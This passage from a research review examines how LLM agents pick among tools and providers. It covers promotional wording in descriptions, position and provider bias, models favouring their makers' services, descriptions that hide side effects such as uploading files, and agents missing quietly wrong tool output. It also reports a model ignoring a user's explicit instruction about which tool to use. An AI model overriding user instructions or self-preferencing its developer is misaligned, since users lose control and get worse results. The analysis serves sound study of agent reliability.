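Suppose two equally good weather services share revenue *r* in proportion to the calls they receive. If neither uses praise, each gets *r*/2. If only one does, praise multiplies its odds of being chosen by κ, so it gets κ/(κ + 1) of the calls and the other gets the rest. Wang estimates from the main tests that κ is about 23 for nano, which would give the service with praise 96% of the calls. If both use praise, each gets *r*/2 again but has also paid the cost *c* of writing it.

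Now take a provider whose rival already uses praise. Joining in earns *r*/2 − *c*, and holding back earns *r*/(κ + 1), so praise pays whenever

*c* < *r*/2 − *r*/(κ + 1).

With κ = 23, the right-hand side is about 0.46*r*, or 92% of the provider's half share. With mini's κ of about 10, it is 82%. The gain is the same if the rival doesn't use praise. A sentence of praise costs almost nothing to write, so both providers will add one and end up slightly worse off than if neither had, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

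The calculation leaves out possible penalties for exaggeration, such as users disconnecting a disappointing tool. It also treats κ as a constant, although Wang found that nano's κ was about 5 for the first tool on the list and 130 for the second. Even when κ is 5, praise is worth up to a third of the total share.

### Whether training could solve the problem

Developers could train models to ignore promotional wording, and the low rates for Opus 4.8 suggest that this can largely be done. Warning the models is less promising. In Wang's exploratory tests, a warning that some tools were commercial partners lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's use of the promoted tool by 12 points and had no detectable effect on the other four models. A "Sponsored" label lowered it by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models, including Sonnet 4.6, but someone has to know which descriptions to label.

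Training is also difficult because a phrase such as "actively maintained" can be useful information or misleading promotion, depending on whether it is true, which the model can't determine. Ignoring all such claims discards the true ones, while accepting them rewards providers who lie.

Faghih and colleagues answer that even a model unaffected by promotional wording would lack evidence about which tool is better. Their baseline supports this. If GPT-4.1 ignored the edits completely, the two descriptions would be effectively identical, and its choice would depend mostly on list order. Shuffling the list would be fair to the providers, but a bad weather service would still get as many calls as a good one.

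Training is still worth doing because it would weaken the incentive to put praise in descriptions, and it could prevent mistakes like the newsletter one, where the description already included the deciding number. When the description doesn't reveal a difference between tools, the model needs another source of information. Faghih and colleagues propose records of how tools have performed in past use.

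## Preferences among providers that do the same job

Comparing two copies of one tool controls for other differences, but on the open market an agent chooses between services that different companies built, named and described. Blankenstein and colleagues tested that choice with a benchmark called BiasBusters. They took real services from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers pay per request to use outside services. A program grouped services with similar text, GPT-4 flagged any that did a different job, and the researchers checked the groups by hand. This produced ten groups of five services, for jobs such as weather forecasting, translation and identifying the language of a text.

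For each group, GPT-4 wrote 100 requests that all five services could answer, and the researchers removed any that favoured one provider. Seven models read each request, reasoned briefly in writing and called at most one service. The researchers ran every request five times, rotating the list of services by one place each time so that each service appeared once in each position. This gave 500 choices per group for each model, and they repeated the whole test three times.

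### Measuring how uneven the choices are

Blankenstein and colleagues treat an even split as the ideal. If a group has *K* services, each should get a share of 1/*K*, and the score is half the total distance from that:

score = ½ × Σ |share − 1/*K*|.

Suppose five weather services get 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the calls. An even share is 20%, so the gaps are 40, 0, 10, 15 and 15 percentage points. They add up to 80 points, which the formula halves to 40, or 0.40, because each misplaced call is counted twice, as one service's surplus and another's shortfall. A score of 0.40 means that 40% of the calls would have to move to make the split even. An even split scores 0, and a model that gives every call to one of the five services scores 0.80.

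The researchers apply this formula once to the providers and once to the slots on the list, then average the two scores. Because of the rotation, a model that always picked the top slot would give each provider 20% of its calls, so it would score 0 for provider preference and 0.80 for position. A model that always picked the same provider would score 0.80 for provider preference and 0 for position. Both would get a combined score of 0.40.

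### What the models chose

| Model | Provider preference | Position effect | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

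These scores are high, given that a model that chose by list position alone would get 0.40. The combined column can mislead, though. Qwen3 235B has the lowest combined score and GPT-4.1 mini shares the highest, yet their provider preferences are almost identical. The whole difference comes from list position. A developer can neutralise that effect by shuffling the list before each request, but this wouldn't change the provider preference.

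In most groups, a model had either a strong provider preference and a weak position effect or the reverse. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models rely more on position when no service stands out. That is plausible, but rotating the providers' order produces some of this pattern by itself, because it spreads calls to the top slot evenly across the providers.

Wang provides some independent support from newer models, using invented tools. When two listings were identical, GPT-5.4-nano chose the first 72 percentage points more often than the second. The gap fell to 47 points when the listings were equivalent but worded differently, and to zero when one of the tools didn't cover the region or language in the request. For GPT-5.4-mini, the gap was about as large with equivalent listings (78 points) as with identical ones.

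How strongly the models preferred particular providers depended on the job. For geocoding, which turns addresses into map coordinates, every model sent most of its calls to one service, and some services got ten times as many calls as others. Since providers on RapidAPI earn money by the request, that could mean ten times the revenue. The models spread their calls more evenly among the language identification services.

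GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3 235B tended to favour and avoid the same services, while GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA had different patterns. Because those five models largely agree, the effects of their preferences on the market mostly add up across users. The effects would partly cancel out if each model had its own arbitrary favourite.

The preferences were fairly robust. Raising GPT-3.5's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0 to 2 lowered its combined score only from about 0.350 to 0.285. Rewording the instructions at the start of the prompt changed which services GPT-3.5 preferred, sometimes drastically, but it still didn't choose evenly among them. Larger versions of Qwen3 were less biased than smaller ones.

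### The search for causes

To find out what the popular services had in common, Blankenstein and colleagues recorded seven features of each of the 50 services. Two measured how closely a service's text matched the requests in meaning. The other five were the service's age, the length of its text, its number of arguments, how easy its description was to read, and how many promotional words such as "robust" it contained.

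Closeness in meaning was the best predictor of a service's share of calls, but none of the features predicted much. The correlation between a service's share and the closeness of its description was 0.41 for Qwen, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. Of the 21 correlations reported for these three models, only the 0.41 and 0.33 are statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one significant result. All seven features together explained less than 40% of the variation in shares for every model, and only 14% for GPT-4.1 mini. With 50 services, seven columns of random numbers would also explain about 14% on average (7 ÷ 49), so the features may not predict GPT-4.1 mini's choices at all.

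Promotional words had almost no correlation with popularity here, although praise had a large effect in the tests with edited descriptions. The two results are compatible because praise added to one of two identical tools is the only difference between them, whereas real services differ in many ways at once. Counting positive words is also a crude measure of how promotional a description is.

The researchers got clearer results by changing the text directly. They scrambled different parts of the listings and measured how many calls moved to another service. Scrambling the descriptions and the text about the arguments moved about 45% of Gemini's calls. Scrambling only the most popular service's description moved 42%, and swapping it with the least popular service's description moved 34%. Scrambling names had a smaller and less consistent effect. GPT-3.5 also responded more to descriptions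 than to names.

Descriptions affect which service models choose, but these results can't be used to predict the choice. Swapping the descriptions of a popular and an unpopular service reversed their popularity in one group, modestly increased the unpopular service's popularity in another, and made hardly any difference in a third. Scrambling the descriptions and arguments, which left the models little meaningful text to go on, made their choices more uneven. This suggests that some of the preference comes from outside the prompt.

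Training could explain these preferences. The researchers further trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language identification service. Another model had written this text in formats such as blog notes, how-to guides and troubleshooting checklists, all of which mentioned the service and its description. The service's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training and ended at 12.8%.

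Exposure can therefore lead a model to choose a service that it had almost never chosen before. Even after heavy exposure, though, the service's share remained well below the 20% that an even split would give it. The experiment also covers only one service and one small model, and it doesn't show how much of the preference in ordinary models comes from exposure.

A model can also learn to prefer a provider when training rewards something else. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, a study of how agents choose among search results, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on pairs of products, always rewarding the choice of the product that better met the request. They labelled each product with an invented shop name, and in one version a particular shop had the better product in 80% of the pairs. After that training, the models chose that shop's product 70–75% of the time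 when both products met the request equally well. Training in which each shop had the better product half the time created no such preference. It also reduced the models' existing preference for Amazon over three other shops from 54–63% to 50–52%.

If the same thing happens with tools, a model could learn to favour a provider because it was better in the training examples. The model would then keep favouring that provider after the advantage had disappeared.

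### Filtering, then choosing at random

Blankenstein and colleagues propose a two-step remedy. A small model (they use Qwen3-14B) reads the request and the list of tools and returns every tool that can do the job. The program then picks one of these at random and shows only that one to the main model, which fills in the arguments. For the Paris forecast, the small model would discard the calculator and keep the three weather services, and the program would pick each service a third of the time.

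The test of the filter used 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate services, of which two to five were suitable. Of the services the filter kept, 99.6% were suitable (its precision), and it kept 88.6% of all the suitable services (its recall). The method should therefore rarely send a request to an unsuitable service, though it sometimes excludes a suitable one.

With GPT-4.1 mini, the combined score fell from 0.380 to 0.094. Provider preference fell from 0.338 to 0.108 and the position effect from 0.422 to 0.079.

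The method can still favour some providers if its filter is biased. When only two of the eight services were suitable, the filter kept both in 54% of cases. Judging from its precision and recall for these requests, it kept exactly one in the other 46%. In those cases, the filter itself chose the provider, because the program had only one left to pick from. The method also calls a second model each time the agent needs a tool, which adds delay and expense.

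### Whether even shares are the right goal

Blankenstein and colleagues define selection bias as a preference unrelated to usefulness, but their score includes every departure from an even split, whatever the reason. They counted the models' choices but didn't measure how quickly or accurately the services answered.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose five weather services give a correct forecast 95%, 90%, 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

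| How the agent chooses | Correct forecasts | Provider preference score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the best service | 95% | 0.80 |
| Always the worst service | 70% | 0.80 |
| At random | 85% | 0 |

Even shares are the right standard only if all the options are equally suitable. If they aren't, an agent that always picks the best option gets the same score as one that always picks the worst, and an agent that picks every option equally often gets a perfect score even though its choices are only average.

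The providers in the benchmark may not be equally useful. Even after filtering and randomisation, GPT-4.1 mini made few calls to one weather service. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest that the model may have had trouble calling this service correctly even when it was the only one on offer. If so, the service was less useful to this model than the other four, and its low share of calls was appropriate.

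The objection doesn't apply to the position effect. A service is equally good in any slot, so a model that changes its choice when the list rotates is responding to something irrelevant. The same is true of the group in which swapping two services' descriptions reversed their popularity, since neither service had changed. These results establish that some of the preference is unrelated to quality, but the provider score doesn't measure how much.

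Even shares also have some merit when nobody knows which service is best. Blankenstein and colleagues argue that providers whose tools do the same thing should earn the same, and that spreading the calls prevents a single poor service from getting most of them. If the current favourites are truly arbitrary, random choice would spread the risk but wouldn't improve the expected result, because an arbitrary pick is as likely to be good as bad. Models favour the same services, so nearly all users could get the 95% service or nearly all could get the 70% one, while random choice would give everyone 85% on average.

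Random choice is therefore a reasonable default only until someone has measured the five services. After that, sending a fifth of the calls to the worst one produces wrong forecasts that could have been avoided.

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models write code that uses services from the company behind the model. The study used 20 programming tasks, such as storing files or passing messages between programs, for which several large companies offer comparable services. Its baseline was how often three models with no known ties to those companies chose each company's services, rather than an equal share for every company. If a service is popular because it is good, the unaffiliated models should choose it often too.

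When the models wrote code directly from a prompt, six of the ten affiliated models favoured their own company's services by a statistically significant margin. The largest margin was 18.8 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the models worked as agents and built a ten-file project, Gemini's margin rose to 39.2 points. The researchers note that a favoured service isn't necessarily inferior. Their baseline also hides any preference that all models share, and the agreement among models in BiasBusters suggests that such preferences are common.

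Song and colleagues came closer to measuring the harm to users. They gave 12 models real searches for products, hotels and scientific papers, and had another model judge which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing the result's source. They compared results that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position on the list. Every model favoured some sources and avoided others. For instance, all 12 favoured Walmart, ten favoured Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia.

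The next comparison covers pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other, and includes only cases in which the agent selected just one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred source and the better one from an avoided source, agents typically selected the worse one 68% of the time. They selected it 2% of the time when the sources were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sources were neutral.

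Some of these choices may not have been mistakes, because a preferred source may have merits that the requirements didn't mention. But relabelling the same item with a preferred source made every model more likely to choose it, usually by a clear margin, so the name itself had an effect. The models were choosing among search results, so the 68% may not apply to tools. The results do show that a preference for a source can outweigh a difference in quality that is visible in the text. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger source preferences than older ones.

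### The habits of coding agents

Coding agents often make this kind of choice without a list of tools. An agent asked to add a database to an app may think of a suitable product and install it. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 requests that didn't name any product, such as "how do i deploy this?" The agent recommended GitHub Actions in 152 of the 162 answers with a clear choice of service for automatically building and testing code, and never made its competitor CircleCI the main recommendation. For payments, it chose Stripe in 64 of the 70 answers with a clear choice.

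Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't separate quality from how often a product appears in the training data. Stripe, for example, may be the best choice for most small projects. Frequency alone doesn't fully explain the choices, because the agent mentioned Redux, a widely used library for managing an app's data, 23 times but never chose it. The agent's choice of database library changed completely from Prisma to Drizzle between model versions. In *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, a plan for an experiment on coding agents, Lulla and Zhang (2026) take this change as a sign that training data shapes the choice more than any stable judgement of quality does. But a newer model could also have learned about real improvements.

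Armature's *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026) describes a beginner with a travel app and a senior engineer with a production system who asked two different agents for a database. Both got Neon, with reasons suited to their situation. Neon may have been right for both of them, or the agents may have found reasons for a choice they would have made anyway. Armature has an interest in the subject because it sells services to companies that want agents to pick their products.

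Agents also tend to stick with providers and tools they have already used. In the ten-file projects that Catal and colleagues studied, Gemini 2.5 Flash often used a Google service in the first file. When it did, it also chose Google in 90.3% of the later files that had no technical need to use the same provider. A human developer might do the same to avoid opening accounts with several companies, but that reason doesn't justify all reuse. In the conversations tested in *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions*, agents kept reusing a tool they had chosen earlier, sometimes when it was the wrong one for the new request.

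The most recent test comes from CircleCI, which had added a button that copies a prompt telling an agent to investigate a failed build with CircleCI's command-line program. Fewer customers ran the command than clicked the button. In *When MCP is present, it always wins*, Sandoval (2026) tried to find out why by giving Claude Sonnet 5 the address of a failed build and asking for a diagnosis. Depending on the condition, the agent could reach CircleCI through an MCP server, the command-line program or direct web requests. There were ten conditions with 27 samples each.

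Claude almost always used the MCP server when it was available, even when explicitly instructed in the prompt to use the command-line program. Without the MCP server, it preferred web requests. When asked why, it said that web requests return structured data and don't require a separate login. The command-line program was already logged in and could return structured data too, but neither fact was in the prompt. When Sandoval added both, along with example commands, the program's use rose from 0% to 100% of sessions. But Claude still preferred the MCP server whenever it was available.

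Sandoval's test is good evidence that a missing fact can determine which tool a model chooses, since adding the facts changed the choice. It is weaker evidence of habit, because an MCP server's tools come with names and arguments that the model can use right away, while the command-line program needed an explanation. The preference could therefore come from the prompt as much as from training. The test also compares three routes to one company's service, with one model and one task, so it doesn't show how Claude would choose between CircleCI and a competitor. Sandoval recorded which route Claude took but didn't report whether the route affected the quality of its diagnoses. The MCP server may therefore have been a good choice where Claude was free to choose, though ignoring the user's instruction was still a fault.

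## How far descriptions match what tools do

Sandoval's test showed that better text can correct some of an agent's choices, but how many depends on what was wrong with the original text.

A weather tool's description might be unclear, like "Gets weather data", which could mean a forecast or current conditions. It might be false, for instance if it describes hourly forecasts but the code returns one figure for the whole day. Or it might be clear and true but incomplete, like "Get the weather forecast for a city on a given day" for a service that takes 20 seconds to answer and is often wrong.

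A provider can fix an unclear description by rewriting it, and someone who reads the code can catch many false ones, but neither step shows how well the tool performs.

### Unclear descriptions

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* ("smell" is programmers' slang for a sign of poor quality), Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) scored the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers. They drew their criteria from Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources. By these criteria, a good description explains the tool's purpose, when and how to use it, its limitations and its arguments. It also gives examples and is long enough to cover all of this. Three small language models from different companies scored each description from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and an average below 3 counted as a defect.

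| Defect | Share of tools |
| --- | --- |
| Limitations missing or vague | 89.8% |
| Little guidance on when or how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Arguments poorly explained | 84.3% |
| Too short or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Examples missing or unhelpful | 77.9% |
| Purpose unclear | 56% |
| At least one of these | 97.1% |

PayPal's own server, for example, describes its `create_invoice` tool in four words: "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

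The 97.1% defect rate is less serious than it sounds, because a description counts as defective if it falls short on any one criterion. One criterion is examples, and agents did not do significantly worse when Hasan and colleagues later removed the examples from improved descriptions. The 56% failure rate for purpose is more worrying, though it includes borderline cases such as an Airbnb search tool, whose scores of 3, 2 and 3 averaged a third of a point below the threshold.

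Wang and colleagues, who ran the test with five equivalent servers, also looked for defects by having GPT-4o-mini compare descriptions with code across 10,831 servers. It reported 3,572 confusing explanations of what a tool does. It also reported 1,285 cases of arguments with no description, or roughly one for every eight servers. The smaller study found poorly explained arguments far more often, at 84.3%. Part of the gap comes from the different standards, since a one-word explanation of an argument passes the larger study's test but can fail the smaller study's. The most common problem, at 7,894 cases, was a tool name that another tool also used, which isn't a fault in either description.

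An unclear description can make an agent use the right tool badly. Hasan and colleagues give the example of a Yahoo Finance tool for past share prices. Its description told the model to supply either a period or a "start and end", but didn't give the exact names of the start and end arguments or the date format. When asked about a single month, the agent used a period instead and fetched several years of prices. A revised description that named `start_date` and `end_date` and gave the date format fixed the problem.

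To test whether better descriptions help more generally, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the tool descriptions in MCP-Universe, a set of 231 realistic tasks in six areas, including finance, maps and web search. They ran the tools to collect real examples and limitations, because a model that only reads the old description might invent them. Four models then attempted the tasks. In the table, a step is roughly one call to the model.

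| Model | Tasks completed: before → after | Average steps: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% → 29.4% | 5.2 → 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 19.9% → 26.0% | 7.8 → 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% → 25.3% | 7.3 → 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 15.6% → 21.2% | 9.5 → 7.0 |

With fuller descriptions, the median gain in task success was 5.85 percentage points, and the median number of steps rose by 67.46%. Of the 24 combinations of four models and six areas, 13 improved, four (16.67%) got worse, and the other seven stayed the same or failed to run. All four models improved on finance tasks, by 15 to 32.5 points, but only one improved on web search.

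These comparisons aren't equally reliable. For the first three models, Hasan and colleagues took the "before" figures from an earlier study instead of running the tasks again, and they used a different search server for the web tasks. They tested only Qwen3-Next with both the old and new descriptions. It gained 5.6 points with the new ones and needed about a quarter fewer steps. But it read a shorter version, without the examples or the explanations of arguments, because it could handle less text. The extra steps with the other models may therefore come from the length of the descriptions, or from differences between the two studies, rather than from clarity.

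Other results also suggest that more text isn't always better. GPT-4.1 solved 23 of the 40 finance tasks with the full descriptions, but 27 when they contained only the purpose and the usage guidance. With only the purpose and the explanations of arguments, it solved 16, the same as with the original text. On the map tasks, the full descriptions worked best.

The guidance for the share-price tool included a fact the agent needed, that the end date should be set one day later than expected. The limitations section vaguely mentioned a contradiction that the agent would have to resolve. The text's usefulness seems to depend on whether it contains the particular fact the agent lacks.

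Even with the new descriptions, every model failed at least 70% of the tasks. The test measured task completion, not which of several equivalent providers the agents chose.

To measure how descriptions affect tool choice, Wang and colleagues kept the code of ten servers the same and wrote descriptions for each that did well or badly on one criterion at a time. GPT-4o-mini chose a tool for 17.8% of requests when its description clearly explained what it did and when to use it, and for 6.2% when it didn't. Accurate descriptions raised the share from 7.1% to 15.9%, and complete ones raised it from 8.4% to 14.3%. Conciseness made little difference.

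The model couldn't see the code, so it couldn't know which description was accurate. The result for accuracy must therefore come from something in the wording, perhaps the more precise explanations of the arguments. A description that was just as precise but wrong might have done equally well.

### False descriptions

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared tool descriptions with the code on 2,214 servers written in Python. On 775 of these servers, or 35%, at least one tool's description didn't match its code. The mismatches affected 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those with a description. Another 2,170 tools had no description. One likely reason is that the Python software kit can build the description from a comment in the code, and leaves it blank if the programmer didn't write one.

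The checking program, DCIChecker, works in several steps:

1. It finds each tool's description and the code that runs when an agent calls the tool.
2. It adds any helper code from the same project, up to three levels down, and picks out sensitive operations such as web requests.
3. It gives all of this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two separate prompts. One asks whether the description and the code are consistent, and the other asks whether they are inconsistent.
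4. If the two answers differ, a further prompt asks the model to compare the reasons for each and decide.

Both prompts are necessary because Claude's answer depended heavily on which one it was given. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, the prompt about consistency caught 47% of the mismatches. The prompt about inconsistency caught all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. The full procedure caught 97%, with 4% false alarms.

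The 97% is probably too high for the full collection. The sample contained 200 tools that the program had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and five of the passed tools had mismatches. In the full collection, the program passed about eight tools for every one it flagged, so the mismatches it missed make up a larger share of the total. If 2.5% of the 15,123 tools it passed have mismatches, it missed about 380 mismatched tools and caught roughly 83% of them overall. Five misses are few to extrapolate from, but the true share of mismatched tools is more likely to be above 11% than below it.

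In 75.2% of the mismatches, the description was wrong or vague about the tool's main function. The most common problem, at 35.4% of all mismatches, was a description that overstated what the code could do. Some descriptions left out a function or described a different task. Others were too vague, such as "Process some data", which is arguably unclear rather than false.

The remaining 24.8% were undeclared side effects. In these cases the tool did its job but also did something that the description left out, such as changing files, using a lot of disk space or sending data to an outside service. Shi and colleagues found these examples in real servers:

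| What the description claims | What the code does |
| --- | --- |
| Provides real-time local weather forecasts | Looks up currency exchange rates |
| Converts a PDF file on the user's own computer | Uploads the file to an outside service |
| Asks the user for approval before submitting an order to an exchange | Submits the order straight away |
| Repeats a message back | Adds a secret key to the reply |

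An agent that calls the first tool gets an answer about the wrong subject. The PDF converter is more troubling because it returns the converted text as expected, and nothing in that text shows that the file has left the computer.

Exaggerated descriptions can also affect which of several similar tools an agent chooses. A file-search tool described as covering local and cloud storage looks more useful than one described as covering only local files, even if both search only local files. Shi and colleagues point out this risk, but they examined individual cases and didn't measure how often agents chose the tool with the exaggerated description.

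Wang and colleagues also found false statements, but in different proportions. They counted 572 cases where the description included behaviour the code lacked, and 931 where the code did something the description omitted. Wrong explanations of an argument's meaning were far more common, at 3,449. A model that relies on such an explanation can pick a suitable tool and still send it the wrong information.

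About 8% of the servers (183) accounted for 60% of the mismatches. A developer who finds one false description therefore has good reason to check the server's other tools.

Checking a tool's code against its description doesn't always show how well the tool works. If a weather tool passes each request to an outside forecasting service, its code can match its description perfectly even when the forecasts are poor.

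### Listed servers that don't run

Anyone comparing a tool with its description has to get the description from outside the official MCP registry, because the registry's format has no place for tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined 72,606 records in the registry and found no tool definitions. A client usually gets them by starting the server or connecting to it.

Only 48.8% of the servers in Afsar's random draw worked. Afsar ran the same test on 24 well-known servers picked by hand, and 16 (66.7%) worked, which suggests that studies of popular servers give too favourable a picture of the market. This may apply to the study by Hasan and colleagues, whose 103 servers came from published benchmarks. Shi and colleagues read source code without running it, so some of the descriptions they checked may belong to servers that don't start.

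The 48.8% is a low estimate of the share of servers that could run, because it counts temporary faults as failures. The sample also covered only servers that users install through npm, a distribution service for JavaScript software. Such servers made up 30.7% of the registry.

A server that won't start is unlikely to mislead an agent choosing among loaded tools, because the host can't get the server's tool list. It wastes the time of a developer, or of an agent searching the registry for a new server to connect. All 2,766 tools on the servers that did start had valid argument definitions, so an agent could format calls to them correctly. Those definitions don't show how good the tools' answers are.

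### Accurate descriptions that leave out quality

*Evaluation Report on MCP Servers* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared seven web-search servers using the same model, prompt and 300 questions in English and Chinese. The table shows six of the servers, with shortened versions of the descriptions listed in the report.

| Server | Description | Correct answers | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
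| Bing | Web, news and image search through Microsoft's Bing | 64.3% | 12 s |
| Firecrawl | Extracts web data with Firecrawl | 58.3% | 15 s |
| Tavily | Search engine for AI agents | 48.0% | 96 s |
| Brave | Web and local search through Brave | 46.6% | 14 s |
| Exa | Search engine designed for AI | 15.0% | 231 s |
| DuckDuckGo | Web search through DuckDuckGo, with page fetching | 13.6% | 64 s |

These descriptions don't help distinguish a server that led to the right answer 64% of the time from one that did so 14% of the time. The phrases about AI may even be misleading, since Exa and Tavily were the two slowest servers in the test.

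The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers' text gives DuckDuckGo 10% instead of 13.6%, and the times include the model's work as well as the search. They also left out runs that failed, so breakdowns didn't count against a server. The test dates from April 2025, and the services may perform very differently now. But the servers differed so much that an agent choosing among them at the time would have needed to know about the differences.

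There is little evidence that a clear description indicates a good service. Hasan and colleagues found no significant difference between the descriptions on 23 official servers and those on 80 community servers, although official servers might be expected to work better. With so few official servers, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference, and who maintains a server is only a rough guide to how well it works. None of these studies tests whether tools with clearer descriptions are faster or more accurate.

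Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, compared the search providers Tavily, Brave and DuckDuckGo question by question. They put all three behind one `web_search` tool, so any difference in the results had to come from the provider, not from how the agent called it. They took 200 questions from two standard collections and had the same model answer each one from each provider's search results.

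They scored the answers with F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. It combines precision (the share of the answer's words that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct words that the answer includes):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "physicist Marie Curie", two of the model's three words are correct, so precision is 2/3. The model included both words of the correct answer, so recall is 1. The F1 score is 2 × 2/3 × 1 ÷ (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. A perfect match scores 1, and an answer with no words in common scores 0.

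The providers differed in cost, speed, success rate and average F1. Tavily won most often, but Brave and DuckDuckGo each did best on a substantial number of questions. The averages hid much of this variation between questions, since Tavily and Brave were only about one percentage point apart overall. Neither price nor speed was enough to identify the best provider for a particular question.

On 85 of the 200 questions, the two best providers tied, so choosing between them made no difference to the answer. On 106 questions, the best provider beat the second best by a wide margin, averaging 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 1. The gap was small on the other nine.

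Chu and colleagues then calculated how well an ideal choice of provider for each question would do. For each question, they picked the provider with the highest F1 among those that answered within 1.065 seconds, and broke ties by picking the cheapest. Compared with always using the best single provider, this cut the cost by 37.5% and improved F1 by 11.8%. It saved money by using the expensive provider only when that provider gave a better answer.

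No agent could follow this rule, because it requires knowing the scores before choosing. The rule also exaggerates how much the providers differ. Suppose three equally good providers each lead to a correct answer half the time, at random. The chance that all three fail on a question is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so someone who already knew the results could pick a successful provider 87.5% of the time. Part of the 11.8% could be this kind of luck. In Chu and colleagues' data, the questions that suited each provider didn't fall into obvious groups, which is what one would expect if luck played a large part.

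Some of the variation seems predictable. In simulations, a router that took account of the question reached an F1 of 0.581, while a version that ignored it reached 0.556. The gap is modest, but reading the question wouldn't improve a router's results if the variation were only luck.

### Why better writing isn't enough

A provider could add its tool's average speed and accuracy to the tool's description. If agents could trust these figures, they could use them to choose between tools that differ as much as Luo and colleagues found. Several proposals for published quality fields are based on this idea. But an average quickly goes out of date and may not apply to the request at hand.

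Speed can change within a single series of tests. Chu and colleagues sent 30 questions to each search provider under three conditions: first with one call after another, then with a short pause between calls, and finally with three streams of calls at once. The table shows the average response times.

| Provider | One after another | With short pauses | Three at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tavily | 1.65 s | 0.15 s | 0.18 s |
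| Brave | 0.68 s | 0.34 s | 0.32 s |
| DuckDuckGo | 2.79 s | 2.58 s | 2.15 s |

Brave was more than twice as fast as Tavily under the first condition, but Tavily was about twice as fast as Brave under the other two. A description that called Tavily the faster service would therefore have been wrong only under the first condition. Oddly, the providers answered faster under the heaviest load. If the questions were the same each time, Tavily may have stored its earlier answers and reused them.

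Failure rates are just as hard to state in a fixed description. All 270 calls in the speed test succeeded, although the providers' success rates had differed on the 200 questions. A provider that tested its service when no calls happened to fail could honestly report that it never failed.

Providers also fix old faults and introduce new ones, and either can change how a tool performs without changing its description. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, identified 3,282 closed bug reports in 279 MCP server projects.

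Providers seldom update even the short summaries of their servers. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, providers changed the descriptions of only 3.3% of servers, while they changed something in the registry entry, such as the version number, for 11.9%. These descriptions summarize whole servers in up to 100 characters, so the descriptions of individual tools may change at a different rate. But even monthly updates couldn't keep up with response times that change from one batch of calls to the next.

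Updating descriptions more often wouldn't solve the problem that a tool's quality depends on the request. Suppose each search service's description included a correct, up-to-date average F1. An agent that chose by those averages would send all 200 of Chu and colleagues' questions to the same provider, including the ones that another provider would have answered better.

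## Whether agents notice that a tool has answered badly

An agent that sends a question to the wrong search provider can recover if it recognises the bad answer and asks another provider. The argument against choosing tools by their descriptions depends on agents not doing this reliably.

A tool can fail visibly, by returning an error or not answering in time, or it can return a bad result that looks normal. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) imitates the second kind by letting a call succeed and then altering the returned content, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list.

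Real tools fail this way too. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audited scientific tools and found that seven of the 15 checked by hand failed on more than half of the test cases. Missing data was the most common problem. The sample is too small to show how common such failures are in general.

### When another tool could do the job

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested nine models on tasks with simulated tools. In 100 of the tasks, the agent could do one step in more than one equivalent way. Whichever tool it picked for that step then failed permanently while the alternatives kept working, so the agent had to switch.

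The table shows how many of these tasks three of the models completed. The "warned" columns are for a prompt telling the model that tools may return unexpected data, that it should check whether results make sense, and that other tools might do the same job.

| Model | No fault | Error message | Wrong content | Error message, warned | Wrong content, warned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 55% | 7% | 70% | 48% |
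| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74% | 68% | 21% | 75% | 47% |
| GLM-5.1 | 77% | 67% | 19% | 69% | 38% |

The models often found the substitute tool when they received an error message, but they mostly carried on when a tool returned wrong content. This is a poor result, because Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose errors that common sense could catch, such as negative prices. The warning helped a great deal, so the models could spot many of these errors but didn't usually look for them.

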